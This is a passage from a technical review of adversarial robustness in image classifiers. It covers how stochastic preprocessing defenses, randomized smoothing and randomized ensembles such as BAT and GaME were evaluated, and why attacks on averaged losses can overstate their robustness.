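Using too few draws can also make a defense look weaker than it is. If a defense averages many runs before it answers, an evaluator who checks the attacked image with only a few runs may count the defense as fooled when the full average would have classified the image correctly. *Stochastic Security* reports that published attacks typically use 10 to 30 draws, and recommends using enough to approximate the full average before declaring an attack successful.

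### The 2018 attacks and a faulty copy

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one machine learning conference. They concluded that seven resisted attack mainly because their gradients were useless to the attacker. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

Athalye and colleagues used EOT against random resizing and padding, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) on 1,000 ImageNet images. Xie and colleagues had reported 32.8 percent accuracy, and the attack reduced it to 0. It also made the network give a wrong label the attacker chose on every image, even when Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the attack worked ten times out of ten. The attack took 1,000 steps with 30 random draws each, which is feasible.

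For SAP, they averaged over ten draws and reported 9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.015 and 0 percent at 0.031. These results were wrong. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that Carlini's implementation of SAP did not average outputs over several runs. This made accuracy on clean images too low, so he doubled the number of draws per layer to bring it back to 83 percent. With twice the draws, SAP drops fewer neurons and differs less from the undefended network.

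Dhillon and Carlini corrected the copy and averaged the outputs over 100 runs. The 2018 attack then stopped working, and SAP's accuracy returned to what its inventors had claimed. Even after more than 10,000 steps, the attack produced the target label on fewer than half the images at a budget of 0.031. Perturbations computed on the undefended network succeeded on 70 percent, a warning sign that had also appeared in the 2018 table.

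The attack that broke stochastic activation pruning (SAP) runs the real defense forward, with neurons dropping out at random, but computes the gradient as if none had dropped out. This is an example of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker replaces a hard-to-differentiate part of the defense with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. The attack reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1 percent.

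SAP therefore failed, but not because attacks averaged over draws. EOT removes noise from a gradient, which doesn't help if the average gradient doesn't reliably point in a direction that increases the loss.

### Barrage of Random Transforms

Later defenses used much more randomness. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues published in 2019, applies a random selection of alterations to each image, in random order and with random settings. The alterations include swirling, added noise, zooming, color changes and JPEG compression, according to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020). Raff and colleagues reported that BaRT had 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defenses on ImageNet.

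BaRT's developers did test it with EOT. But some of its transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient, so they trained a small neural network to imitate each one and took gradients through the imitations. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and found that these imitations had made the attack weak. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

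Without an attack, the rebuilt BaRT classified 88.1 percent of images correctly. Three attacks lowered this accuracy by different amounts, depending on how they handled the alterations when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 52.3 percent when the attack used the imitations, to 36.5 percent when it ignored the alterations, and to 25.2 percent when it used exact gradients where they existed and imitations for the rest. All three attacks averaged over draws, so the 27-point difference between the first and the last comes entirely from the quality of the gradients.

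One cause is that each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away. Cropping a 224-pixel-wide image moves some pixels much further, so no amount of training could make such a network imitate a crop.

To give the defender a better chance, Sitawarin and colleagues then built a similar defense from alterations with exact gradients and searched automatically for the settings that made it most robust. The table shows its accuracy in percent, with a budget of 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They combined AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, with ten draws of EOT.

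| | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.0 | 81.1 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5 | 61.1 |
| PGD with EOT | 70.8 | 33.8 |
| Their new attack | 6.3 | 29.9 |

On Imagenette, an evaluator who did the expected thing and used PGD with EOT would have overestimated robustness by at least 64 points.

The new attack still averages over draws, but it averages the network's raw scores first and then computes a single loss from the gap between the correct label and the best wrong one. This gives less noisy gradients than averaging many separate losses. The attack also reduces the part of the gradient that varies most from draw to draw, a technique taken from attacks designed to transfer between networks, and it uses momentum, so each step partly follows the directions of earlier ones. With momentum but not the new loss, the attack lowered accuracy on Imagenette only to 23 percent. With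 the other two changes but no momentum, it lowered accuracy only to 51 percent. The full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy leveled off.

Sitawarin and colleagues explain the improvement with a result from optimization theory. For a smooth convex problem, the error after $T$ steps is of order $1/T+\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradient. When the noise term dominates, halving $\sigma$ reduces the error as much as taking four times as many steps. A network's loss is not convex, so the result is only a guide, but in their measurements the attacks with the least noisy gradients were also the strongest.

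The random defense did worse than adversarial training alone on both data sets. An adversarially trained network without randomness kept 37.1 percent accuracy on Imagenette and 45.3 percent on CIFAR-10. The random defense kept 8.7 and 41.3 percent when Sitawarin and colleagues trained it on their own attack. They had to limit the attack to 50 steps during training, far fewer than it needs to work well.

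In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) attacked BaRT, with its original alterations, on CIFAR-10. With ten alterations per image, accuracy was 59.5 percent under a momentum attack without averaging. Averaging reduced it to 43.2 percent in one version of the attack and 23.2 percent in another; their labels suggest they used 10 and 50 draws. With only one alteration per image, accuracy was 3.2 percent under the first version and 4.3 percent under the second, so the additional draws did not help. The number of draws an attacker needs seems to grow with the amount of randomness, and an evaluator cannot reuse the number from one defense when testing another.

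### Why RobustBench excludes random defenses

RobustBench ranks defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack. If it admitted random defenses, the tuned defense would rank well above the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, with 61.1 percent against 45.3 percent. The stronger attack shows that the tuned defense's accuracy under attack is at most 29.9 percent, so it should rank below the network.

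AutoAttack does badly against random defenses because it usually stops working on an image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong. This is sensible against a deterministic classifier, which will be wrong every time. But a random classifier may have been wrong by chance, in which case the attack returns a perturbation that usually fails. An attacker should keep going until the expected loss is as high as possible. A benchmark that applies one attack to every entry can't easily allow for this, so excluding random defenses keeps the ranking meaningful, though it does not prove that every excluded defense is weak.

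Few of these defenses have turned out to be strong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) conclude in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that randomness rarely helps a defense unless there is a principled reason to include it.

### Why training for accuracy removes the protection

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao and colleagues asked why random preprocessing should protect a network at all. They first reran several published attacks with only one random draw per step. Against random resizing and padding, 200 of these steps fooled the network on every image. Their rerun of the attack on SAP also succeeded every time, but it used the 2018 code and may have the same fault.

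Explicit averaging had been unnecessary because a long attack already averages over the randomness across its steps. In the earlier example, a single draw gives the right sign 58 percent of the time. Over 100 small steps, the pixel moves the right way about 58 times and the wrong way about 42, for a net movement of about 16 steps in the right direction. Explicit averaging helped only when the defense was very noisy. When Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet images, an attack using 100 steps with ten draws each made the network give the attacker's chosen label on 40.3 percent of images, compared with 34.8 percent for 1,000 steps with one draw each.

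Defenders who add more randomness also need to train the network on heavily altered images, because otherwise it makes many mistakes on them. They train it until it gives the same answer whatever the random draw, a property called invariance. A perfectly invariant network answers as it would have without the random alteration, so the alteration provides no protection.

Gao and colleagues prove this for a simple problem. The inputs come from the two bell curves in the earlier example of a pure equilibrium, with means of $-1$ and $1$, and the undefended classifier labels an input by its sign. The defense adds random noise with a mean of 1. The table gives values from their formulas, in percent, for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker's budget of 1/2. They measure robustness as the share of initially correct answers that remain correct under attack. The last column gives accuracy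 under attack over all inputs, the measure used for ensembles.

| | Accuracy, no attack | Correct answers that survive | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Noise, original boundary | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Noise, boundary refitted | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| Noise, refitted, majority vote over many draws | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

With the original boundary, the noise raises the share of correct answers that survive the attack. Refitting the boundary to the noisy data makes the classifier more accurate but lowers that share, and a majority vote restores the undefended classifier exactly. In the last column, accuracy under attack is never higher than it was without noise. The noise appears to help only because the measure excludes answers that the noise had already made wrong before the attack. Gao and colleagues write that the robustness of such defenses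 comes from the errors they introduce.

Their experiments with real images gave the same result. They applied up to six of BaRT's alterations to Imagenette images and gave the attack a budget of 8/255. Training the network on altered images raised its accuracy on unattacked images above 90 percent, but the attack's success rate also rose to nearly 100 percent.

DiffPure (2022) is a later, more elaborate form of random preprocessing. It cleans each image through a random diffusion process before classifying it, using a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from images. An attacker who wants exact gradients has to follow the computation back through the whole cleaning process, and one who averages over the randomness has to repeat this for every draw. This much computation may make an attack impractical for an evaluator without making the classifier more robust. Gao and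 colleagues regarded DiffPure as the same type of defense as those they had studied, but judged that establishing how robust it is would take substantial effort.

### Randomized smoothing certifies a vote

Randomized smoothing also adds random noise to the image, but it comes with a proof. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the system makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose a noisy copy gets label A with probability $p>1/2$. If an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, that probability is still at least

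$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The bound stays above 1/2 as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so within this radius no attack can change the result of the vote, however clever it is.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.64. At a distance of 0.3, at least 75 percent of the noisy copies still get label A, so the vote returns A with certainty. A system that answered from a single noisy copy could be wrong a quarter of the time at that distance, compared with a tenth of the time without an attack. The certificate therefore applies only to the vote. In practice, the system must estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies, which leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

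The attacks by Gao and colleagues on networks with added Gaussian noise do not contradict the theorem, because changing every number in a 224-by-224 color image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length about 12, far outside a radius of 0.64.

The vote over all possible noise is a deterministic classifier, and the random copies are only used to compute it. A randomized ensemble has no such certificate because it uses a single random draw for each query.

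## How were randomized ensembles built, and what robustness did they report?

The members of a randomized ensemble need to fail on different perturbations, but a perturbation made against one network often fools others trained separately on the same images. Pinot and colleagues tried to solve this problem by training a second classifier on the adversarial examples that fooled the first, Meunier and colleagues by training all the members together against attacks on the whole mixture, and Rathbun and colleagues by combining existing defenses that work in very different ways.

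### Boosted Adversarial Training

BAT starts by adversarially training a classifier $h_1$ using 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. It then attacks $h_1$ with PGD on the training images and trains a second network, $h_2$, in the standard way on the perturbed images and their correct labels. These images stay fixed, with no attacks on $h_2$ during training. BAT chooses the sampling weights by grid search, and the reported results use 0.8 for $h_1$ and 0.2 for $h_2$.

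In the theory's terms, $h_2$ stands in for the defender's best response to the attack on $h_1$. BAT is named after boosting, which trains classifiers one after another, each concentrating on the examples its predecessors got wrong. In BAT, those are the adversarial examples. Boosting normally combines its classifiers by a weighted vote, whereas BAT picks one at random.

BAT also resembles the opening of fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the opponent's mix of moves so far. In the two-by-two game with $f_1$ and $f_2$, the defender would keep switching between the classifiers, and the share of rounds spent on each would approach one half. Each round could require training a new deep network. Pinot and colleagues considered this impractical, and BAT stops after a single response.

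The paper also describes a version with more members. Each new member trains in the ordinary way on adversarial examples against the current mixture and receives weight $\alpha$, while the trainer multiplies all earlier weights by $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.2$, three members would have weights of 0.64, 0.16 and 0.20. Searching for $\alpha$ takes more computation with three members than with two. The first two networks don't depend on $\alpha$, so they can be trained once and reused for every value. But the third member's training images depend on the weights of the first two, so each value of $\alpha$ requires a new third network. The published results are for two members only.

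### The original tests of BAT

Pinot and colleagues tested BAT on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. All the networks were wide residual networks with 28 layers. The table gives accuracy in percent. An ordinary network scored zero under every attack in the table.

| | No attack | PGD, 8/255 | Carlini-Wagner, 0.4 | Carlini-Wagner, 0.6 | Carlini-Wagner, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
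| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83 | 42 | 60 | 47 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10, BAT | 80 | 55 | 60 | 57 | 53 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 58 | 26 | 38 | 29 | 22 |
| CIFAR-100, BAT | 56 | 40 | 45 | 41 | 38 |

Both attacks ran for 100 steps, five times as many as in training. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget, so the testers discarded any perturbation whose $\ell_2$ length exceeded the threshold at the top of the column and scored the clean image instead. They chose 0.8 as the largest threshold because the perturbations it allows fill about the same volume as those within the PGD budget.

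On CIFAR-10, BAT has no advantage over the adversarially trained network at a threshold of 0.4 but leads by 18 points at 0.8. Pinot and colleagues conclude that BAT is especially robust when the budget is large. However, when the threshold doubled, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell by 25 points and BAT's by only 7. The attack may simply have found few short perturbations against the mixture, since perturbations over the threshold are discarded and their images counted as clean.

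The baseline was also weaker than the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, which kept 45.8 percent accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at the same budget. Pinot and colleagues trained without data augmentation, such as random cropping and flipping, which may explain the difference.

Pinot and colleagues evaluated their defense carefully by the standards of 2020. The usual advice for random defenses was to attack with EOT, and they used the known sampling weights to compute the expectation exactly, both in the attack and in the final score. They ran PGD from three random starting points and kept the best perturbation. Doubling the number of steps to 200 made no difference. Accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew, so the evaluation passed a standard check for useless gradients. These checks show that PGD was good at maximizing its objective, but not that the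 objective was the right one for a randomized ensemble.

That objective was the loss of the averaged logits (the raw scores a network computes before turning them into probabilities). Averaging logits was recommended for noise-based defenses. But the average of the members' logits is the output of an averaged ensemble, so PGD was in effect attacking a deterministic classifier built from the same two networks.

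Pinot and colleagues noticed part of the problem when they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack. A network with added noise produces logits in roughly the same range on every run, but two separately trained networks can produce very different logits for the same image. For some images, averaging the two networks' losses gave a better perturbation than averaging their logits, so they ran the attack both ways and kept whichever perturbation caused the higher expected error. They don't describe doing the same for PGD, which they used to get their main result of 55 percent.

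### What the reported scores imply

The comparison of 55 with 42 percent overstates what the second classifier contributed. The supplementary material shows that BAT's first classifier alone scored 46 percent under PGD, because Pinot and colleagues had selected it for robustness, which left it with a lower clean accuracy of 77 percent. Adding $h_2$ therefore gained 9 points, and the other 4 came from starting with a more robust network. When they started from the 42 percent network instead, the mixture scored 52 percent.

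The attack on the mixture appears to have been weak. By these figures, an attacker who did not know about $h_2$ could run PGD on $h_1$ and fool it on 54 percent of images. The system draws $h_1$ 80 percent of the time, so its error would be at least $0.8\times0.54=0.432$ and its accuracy at most 56.8 percent, even if $h_2$ classified every attacked image correctly. The attack that used full knowledge of both networks lowered accuracy to 55 percent, only about 2 points below that bound.

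The attacker could also target $h_2$ on the images where $h_1$ holds out. Suppose $h_2$ is as easy to fool as an ordinary network, which is plausible given its training. The attacker then fools $h_1$ on 54 percent of images, each of which scores at most 0.2, and fools $h_2$ on the other 46 percent, each of which scores at most 0.8. The mixture's accuracy would be at most

$$0.54\times0.2+0.46\times0.8=0.476,$$

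or 47.6 percent, which is less than two points above $h_1$ alone. This calculation doesn't require a single perturbation that fools both networks. If such perturbations exist, the accuracy is lower still, and later attacks did push BAT well below its reported score.

The CIFAR-100 result is odd in another way. The first member's accuracy under attack isn't given, but suppose the attack on the mixture reduced it to 31 percent, five points above the baseline. Then $h_2$ must have classified about 76 percent of the attacked images correctly, although an ordinary network manages only 62 percent on clean ones. $h_2$ may have learned to recognize the perturbations. PGD uses the correct label to compute a perturbation, so the perturbation can contain information about that label, and $h_2$ was trained on images altered this way.

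### Training the members together

Meunier and colleagues train every member on attacks against the current mixture, so the second member is not left undefended. Their method alternately updates the networks and the sampling weights.

For the weights, the procedure with a convergence guarantee needs the best attack on the mixture in every round. Their alternative uses entropic regularization, which replaces the maximum over all perturbations with a smoother quantity. For each training example, it draws $m$ random perturbations $u_1,\dots,u_m$ within the budget and computes

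$$\tau\,\log\!\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\big(\ell(u_j)/\tau\big)\Big),$$

where $\ell(u_j)$ is the weighted average loss of the members on the example altered by $u_j$, and $\tau$ sets the amount of smoothing. If two sampled perturbations have losses of 0.2 and 0.8, the formula gives 0.54 for $\tau=1$, close to their mean of 0.5. For $\tau=0.1$ it gives 0.73, and for $\tau=0.01$ it gives 0.79, close to the maximum.

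The formula is smooth and convex in the sampling weights, so a standard method finds the best weights quickly. Its error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, compared with the square root for the first procedure. A smaller $\tau$ approximates the true maximum more closely, but the bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{1/\tau}$ for the zero-one loss, which is about 22,000 at $\tau=0.1$. The approximation also requires near-worst perturbations to make up a reasonable share of all those allowed. This was likely true of the two-dimensional problem described earlier, where 1,000 random points per example probably came close to the worst attack. But an image has 3,072 numbers to change, and random perturbations of it rarely do much harm.

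For CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues found perturbations with a version of PGD adapted to mixtures. In each training step, they ran 10 steps of this attack against the whole mixture on a batch of images, then picked one member at random and updated only that member on the perturbed images. They updated the sampling weights after a set number of training steps. With one member, the method is the same as ordinary adversarial training.

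They trained mixtures of up to four 18-layer residual networks at a perturbation budget of 8/255. To test them, they adapted Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, to randomized classifiers and ran it for 100 steps from five starting points with two different losses. Accuracy under attack was little more than one percentage point higher than a single network's, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Training took about 4 times as long as ordinary adversarial training for two members, 8 times for three and 12 times for four.

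It is hard to tell whether a gain this small came from the ensemble or from how Meunier and colleagues chose their models. They ran each setup twice and kept the better run. Within each run, they kept the version that did best against PGD on the test images, which makes the final score on those images somewhat optimistic. Larger ensembles also trained for more epochs (passes through the training data), which gave more versions to choose from. Meunier and colleagues say that the computation required for the experiments made it difficult to draw precise conclusions. Still, they trained the ensemble members against attacks on the mixture, and the gain they reported was far smaller than BAT's.

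### Mixing existing defenses

Game Theoretic Mixed Experts (GaME), by Rathbun and colleagues, combines existing defenses without training new networks. It measures how each defense does against each attack in a list of existing attacks, then computes the best sampling weights for the resulting table.

The first version used seven defenses on CIFAR-10, including BaRT, adversarially trained networks of two different designs, and spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. Another, Trash is Treasure, alters each incoming image using an attack on one network, then passes the result to a second network trained on such images. In a test with eight defenses, adversarial examples made against one defense fooled another only 22 percent of the time on average. Fewer than 1 percent of those made against the simplest form of BaRT fooled an adversarially trained vision transformer.

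Let $R_{ij}$ be the accuracy of defense $i$ on images perturbed by attack $j$. The defender looks for sampling weights $\lambda_i$ that make the guaranteed accuracy $r$ as high as possible:

$$\max_{\lambda,\,r}\; r\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \lambda_i R_{ij}\ge r\;\text{ for every attack } j,$$

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly and quickly. The solution is a mixed equilibrium of the game in which the attacker may use only the listed attacks.

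An invented example shows how much that restriction matters. The table gives the accuracy of two defenses, in percent, under three attacks.

| | Attack aimed at A | Attack aimed at B | Attack aimed at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 50 | 90 | 55 |
| Defense B | 80 | 10 | 20 |

If the list contains only the first two attacks, the program gives A a weight of 0.64 and guarantees 61 percent accuracy, 11 points more than A alone. An attacker who then uses the third attack reduces accuracy to 42 percent, worse than A alone. If the list had included the third attack, the program would have given A a weight of 0.92 and guaranteed only 52 percent.

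Rathbun and colleagues developed the Multi-Agent Gradient Expectation attack (MAGE) to attack several ensemble members jointly. At each step, MAGE computes a weighted sum of the members' gradients, averaging over random draws for members that are themselves random. Each gradient has one weight per pixel value, and MAGE can adjust these weights during the attack, but it still attacks a weighted combination of the members' losses.

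The defender in GaME can also draw a group of defenses and let them vote. If the vote is tied, the defender may declare the image adversarial. To beat this kind of detection, a variant of MAGE called MAGE-D tries to push the other members toward a wrong label that some members already give. Against a detector made of undefended networks on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, MAGE failed on 83 percent of images and MAGE-D on none.

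On CIFAR-10, the first version of GaME kept 63 percent accuracy under the worst listed attack, compared with 45 percent for the best single defense. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 24.5 and 11 percent. With detection, GaME's figures rose to 82.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 57.4 percent on Tiny ImageNet, but its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 96.2 to 82.9 percent.

For the journal version in 2025, Rathbun and colleagues added a stronger network, adversarially trained on extra images from a diffusion model. Alone, this network kept 70 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack against it, more than the entire earlier ensemble without detection. The new ensemble with detection was 18 points more robust than this network, but the comparison favors the ensemble because flagging an attacked image counts as a success and the single network cannot flag images. On Tiny ImageNet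 without detection, the best ensemble averaged 49.3 percent across clean and attacked accuracy, and the single network averaged 47.3 percent.

These results also assume a weaker attacker than the usual threat model. The attacker in GaME picks one attack and uses it on every image, whereas adversarial risk is defined by the most damaging perturbation for each image. The journal version adds a test, Ada-GaME, in which the attacker knows the weights and picks the most damaging listed attack for each image. The same average for the ensemble with detection then fell from 88.6 to 76.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 56.6 to 46.8 percent on Tiny ImageNet. Both are below the 83.2 and 47.3 percent that the single diffusion-trained network scored against its own strongest attack, though the tests are not identical. Rathbun and colleagues left single defenses out of this comparison because, they said,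 the designers of such defenses do not usually test them this way. Ada-GaME did beat an ensemble with equal weights.

Even the image-by-image attacker could use only the attacks on the list. For eight defenses on CIFAR-10, the list contained 64 attacks: one on each defense, plus MAGE and MAGE-D on each of the 28 pairs. None targeted three or more defenses at once, although the ensemble could draw on all eight. Rathbun and colleagues explain that attacks on larger groups would have required too many experiments, and that MAGE works poorly against more than two defenses.

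## Why can an attack on the average miss, and how does attacking the members one by one succeed?

The PGD attack on BAT and the MAGE attack on GaME both combine the members' gradients and move the image in the combined direction. This works well if one direction crosses several members' decision boundaries. If the members are vulnerable in different directions, the combined direction may not cross any boundary, and attacking a single member would work better.

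Perdomo and Singer warned in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019), a year before BAT appeared, that an attack on the average of several classifiers may be "arbitrarily ineffective". In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag explained how this happens in randomized ensembles and designed Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers (ARC), which attacks the members one at a time. ARC reduced BAT's accuracy below that of a single adversarially trained network.

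### Averaging the wrong loss

As Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out, an attacker who maximizes the weighted average of the members' zero-one losses is pursuing exactly the right objective. But PGD needs a smooth substitute, so averaged-loss PGD maximizes the average cross-entropy instead:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,L(f_i(x+\delta),y).$$

(Some papers call this attack adaptive PGD or APGD. It is not the same as Auto-PGD.)

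For a single classifier with two labels, the replacement does not weaken the attack. Cross-entropy is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, and it exceeds 0.69 exactly when the classifier is wrong. The perturbation with the highest cross-entropy therefore fools the classifier if any perturbation does. An average of several cross-entropies has no such threshold. The table shows four possible perturbations of one image for an ensemble of two equally weighted members.

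| Perturbation | Member 1's probability for the correct label | Member 2's probability for the correct label | Average cross-entropy | Expected zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.90 | 2.36 | 0.5 |

An attack on the average cross-entropy ranks A above B, although A fools neither member and B fools one. It also ranks D above C, although C fools both members and D fools only one. This happens because cross-entropy increases as the image moves toward a boundary, even if the image never crosses it, and keeps increasing long after the image has crossed one.

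If the perturbation with the highest average cross-entropy fools neither member, running the attack longer or from more starting points only finds that perturbation more reliably.

### The auxiliary classifier

Dbouk and Shanbhag analyzed the attack for the simplest members, linear classifiers with two labels. Member $i$ computes $f_i(x)=w_i^\top x+b_i$ and answers $1$ if the result is positive and $-1$ otherwise. Its cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-yf_i(x)})$, where $y$ is the correct label, and the gradient of this loss is

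$$-y\,\lambda_i w_i,\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y f_i(x)}}.$$

The number $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and equals the probability that the member assigns to the wrong label. The gradient of the average loss is then

$$g=-y\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\lambda_i w_i.$$

PGD uses only the direction of the gradient and sets the step length separately. It would therefore take the same step against a single linear classifier with the weight vector $\sum_i\alpha_i\lambda_i w_i$, which Dbouk and Shanbhag call an auxiliary classifier. Their Theorem 4.1 states that averaged-loss PGD on the ensemble gives the same perturbation at every step as ordinary PGD on a sequence of auxiliary classifiers. The auxiliary classifier changes at each step because the $\lambda_i$ change as the image moves.

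The auxiliary classifier doesn't have to be a member of the ensemble, so the system may never use it to answer a query. Its bias doesn't affect the attack, so its boundary could be anywhere.

The factors $\lambda_i$ add a further distortion. If two members have sampling weights and weight vectors of equal size, one that gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9 contributes nine times as much to the sum as one that gives it 0.1. The attack therefore focuses most on members it has already fooled.

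Dbouk and Shanbhag describe the attack by Pinot and colleagues as averaging the loss, although the PGD attack on BAT averaged the logits. They expect both versions to have the same weakness. For linear members, averaging the logits gives a single auxiliary classifier with weight vector $\sum_i\alpha_i w_i$, which is the averaged ensemble. Neural networks aren't linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but the gradient of their average loss is still a weighted sum of the members' gradients.

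### An example at 120 degrees

Suppose two equally weighted linear members both classify an input correctly. Each has a weight vector of length 1 and a boundary 0.85 from the input, and the attacker's budget is 1 in the Euclidean norm. Let the attack directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the unit vectors pointing straight at the two boundaries. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the input by $u_i^\top\delta$ toward boundary $i$, and fools member $i$ if $u_i^\top\delta > 0.85$.

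If the attack directions are 120 degrees apart, their bisector makes an angle of 60 degrees with each. A perturbation of length 1 along the bisector therefore advances $\cos 60^\circ=0.5$ toward each boundary. A perturbation of length 1 along $u_1$ advances 1 toward the first boundary but moves 0.5 away from the second, since $\cos 120^\circ=-0.5$.

| Perturbation | Advance toward boundary 1 | Advance toward boundary 2 | Average cross-entropy | Expected accuracy |
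|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Along $u_1$ | 1 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| Along $u_2$ | −0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| Along the bisector | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 1 |

Attacking either member alone halves the ensemble's accuracy. This is the best possible attack, because no perturbation within the budget can advance more than 0.5 toward both boundaries at once. But the average cross-entropy is highest along the bisector, where both members still classify the input correctly. An averaged-loss attack with small steps ends up there from almost any starting point, so an evaluator who relied on it would measure 100 percent accuracy.

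The averaged ensemble of these two members is robust at this input. Its weight vector has length 0.5, so its boundary is $0.85/0.5=1.7$ away, well outside the budget. The attack therefore fails against the average, but the system being tested draws one member at a time.

The result also depends on how confident the members are. Making both weight vectors and both biases ten times as large would leave the decision boundaries, and therefore the zero-one loss, unchanged. But the average cross-entropy would become 0.03 along the bisector and 0.85 along $u_1$. An attack from a random starting point would then usually fool one of the members, while an attack from the unaltered input would still follow the bisector, because the two members' gradients are equally large there. So whether averaged-loss PGD fails in this arrangement depends on the scale of the members' scores, which doesn't affect the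 ensemble's robustness.

The reverse hinge loss that Perdomo and Singer used, $\max(yf_i(x),0)$, doesn't solve the problem either. The attacker minimizes this loss, which is zero once the member is wrong, so pushing a fooled member further doesn't lower it. They prove that when the members are linear, PGD can bring the weighted sum of these losses arbitrarily close to its minimum. This is useful when some perturbation fools every member, since the minimum is then zero. At 120 degrees no such perturbation exists. The two losses add up to 0.70 along the bisector and 1.35 along $u_1$, so minimizing their sum also leads to the bisector.

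A member that the attacker cannot fool can make an attack on the average fail. Suppose the first member's boundary is 0.85 away, the second's is 1.2 away, beyond the budget, and the attack directions are at right angles. The best attack ignores the second member. But the perturbation that maximizes the average cross-entropy moves only 0.81 toward the first boundary, so it fools neither member.

The problem can get worse with more members. If $M$ attack directions are at right angles to one another, a perturbation that weights them equally moves only $1/\sqrt{M}$ of the budget toward each boundary. That is half the budget with four members and a third with nine.

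Some training methods for averaged ensembles deliberately make the members' gradients point in different directions. Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that using these methods for a randomized ensemble can artificially raise its score under averaged-loss PGD. The score could rise even if every member were still as easy to fool.

### Consistency

Dbouk and Shanbhag call an attack consistent if it finds a perturbation that lowers the expected accuracy whenever all members classify an input correctly and some perturbation within the budget fools at least one of them. The perturbation it finds doesn't have to be the best one.

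Their Theorem 4.2 states that averaged-loss PGD is inconsistent. The proof uses two equally weighted linear members with opposite weight vectors, $w$ and $-w$, and the same positive bias. Their boundaries lie on opposite sides of the input, each at a Euclidean distance of half the attacker's budget, so the attacker can easily fool either one. But at the unaltered input, both members are equally confident, so their gradients cancel exactly and the attack never moves. The same happens from any starting point equally far from both boundaries.

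This proves that the attack is not guaranteed to succeed, but it does succeed if the starting point is even slightly closer to one member's boundary. That member's $\lambda_i$ is then larger, and the attack moves toward the boundary until it crosses it. A random starting point is almost always slightly closer to one boundary. The example at 120 degrees is stronger evidence against averaged-loss PGD, because there the attack fails from nearly every starting point.

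### How ARC attacks linear members

ARC begins with no perturbation and goes through the members once, from the largest sampling weight to the smallest. For each member, it takes four steps.

1. It computes the distance to the member's boundary, $\zeta_i=|f_i(x)|/\|w_i\|_q$. The norm $q$ depends on the norm of the budget. It is the Euclidean norm for an $\ell_2$ budget, and the sum of absolute values for an $\ell_\infty$ budget.
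2. It finds the direction $g_i$ that reaches the boundary soonest. For an $\ell_2$ budget, this is $-y\,w_i/\|w_i\|_2$. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it is $-y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$.
3. It adds this direction, multiplied by a step coefficient $\beta$, to the current perturbation $\delta$, and rescales the sum to the full budget: $\hat\delta=\epsilon\,(\delta+\beta g_i)/\|\delta+\beta g_i\|$.
4. It runs every member on $x+\hat\delta$ and keeps $\hat\delta$ if the ensemble's expected accuracy is no higher than before.

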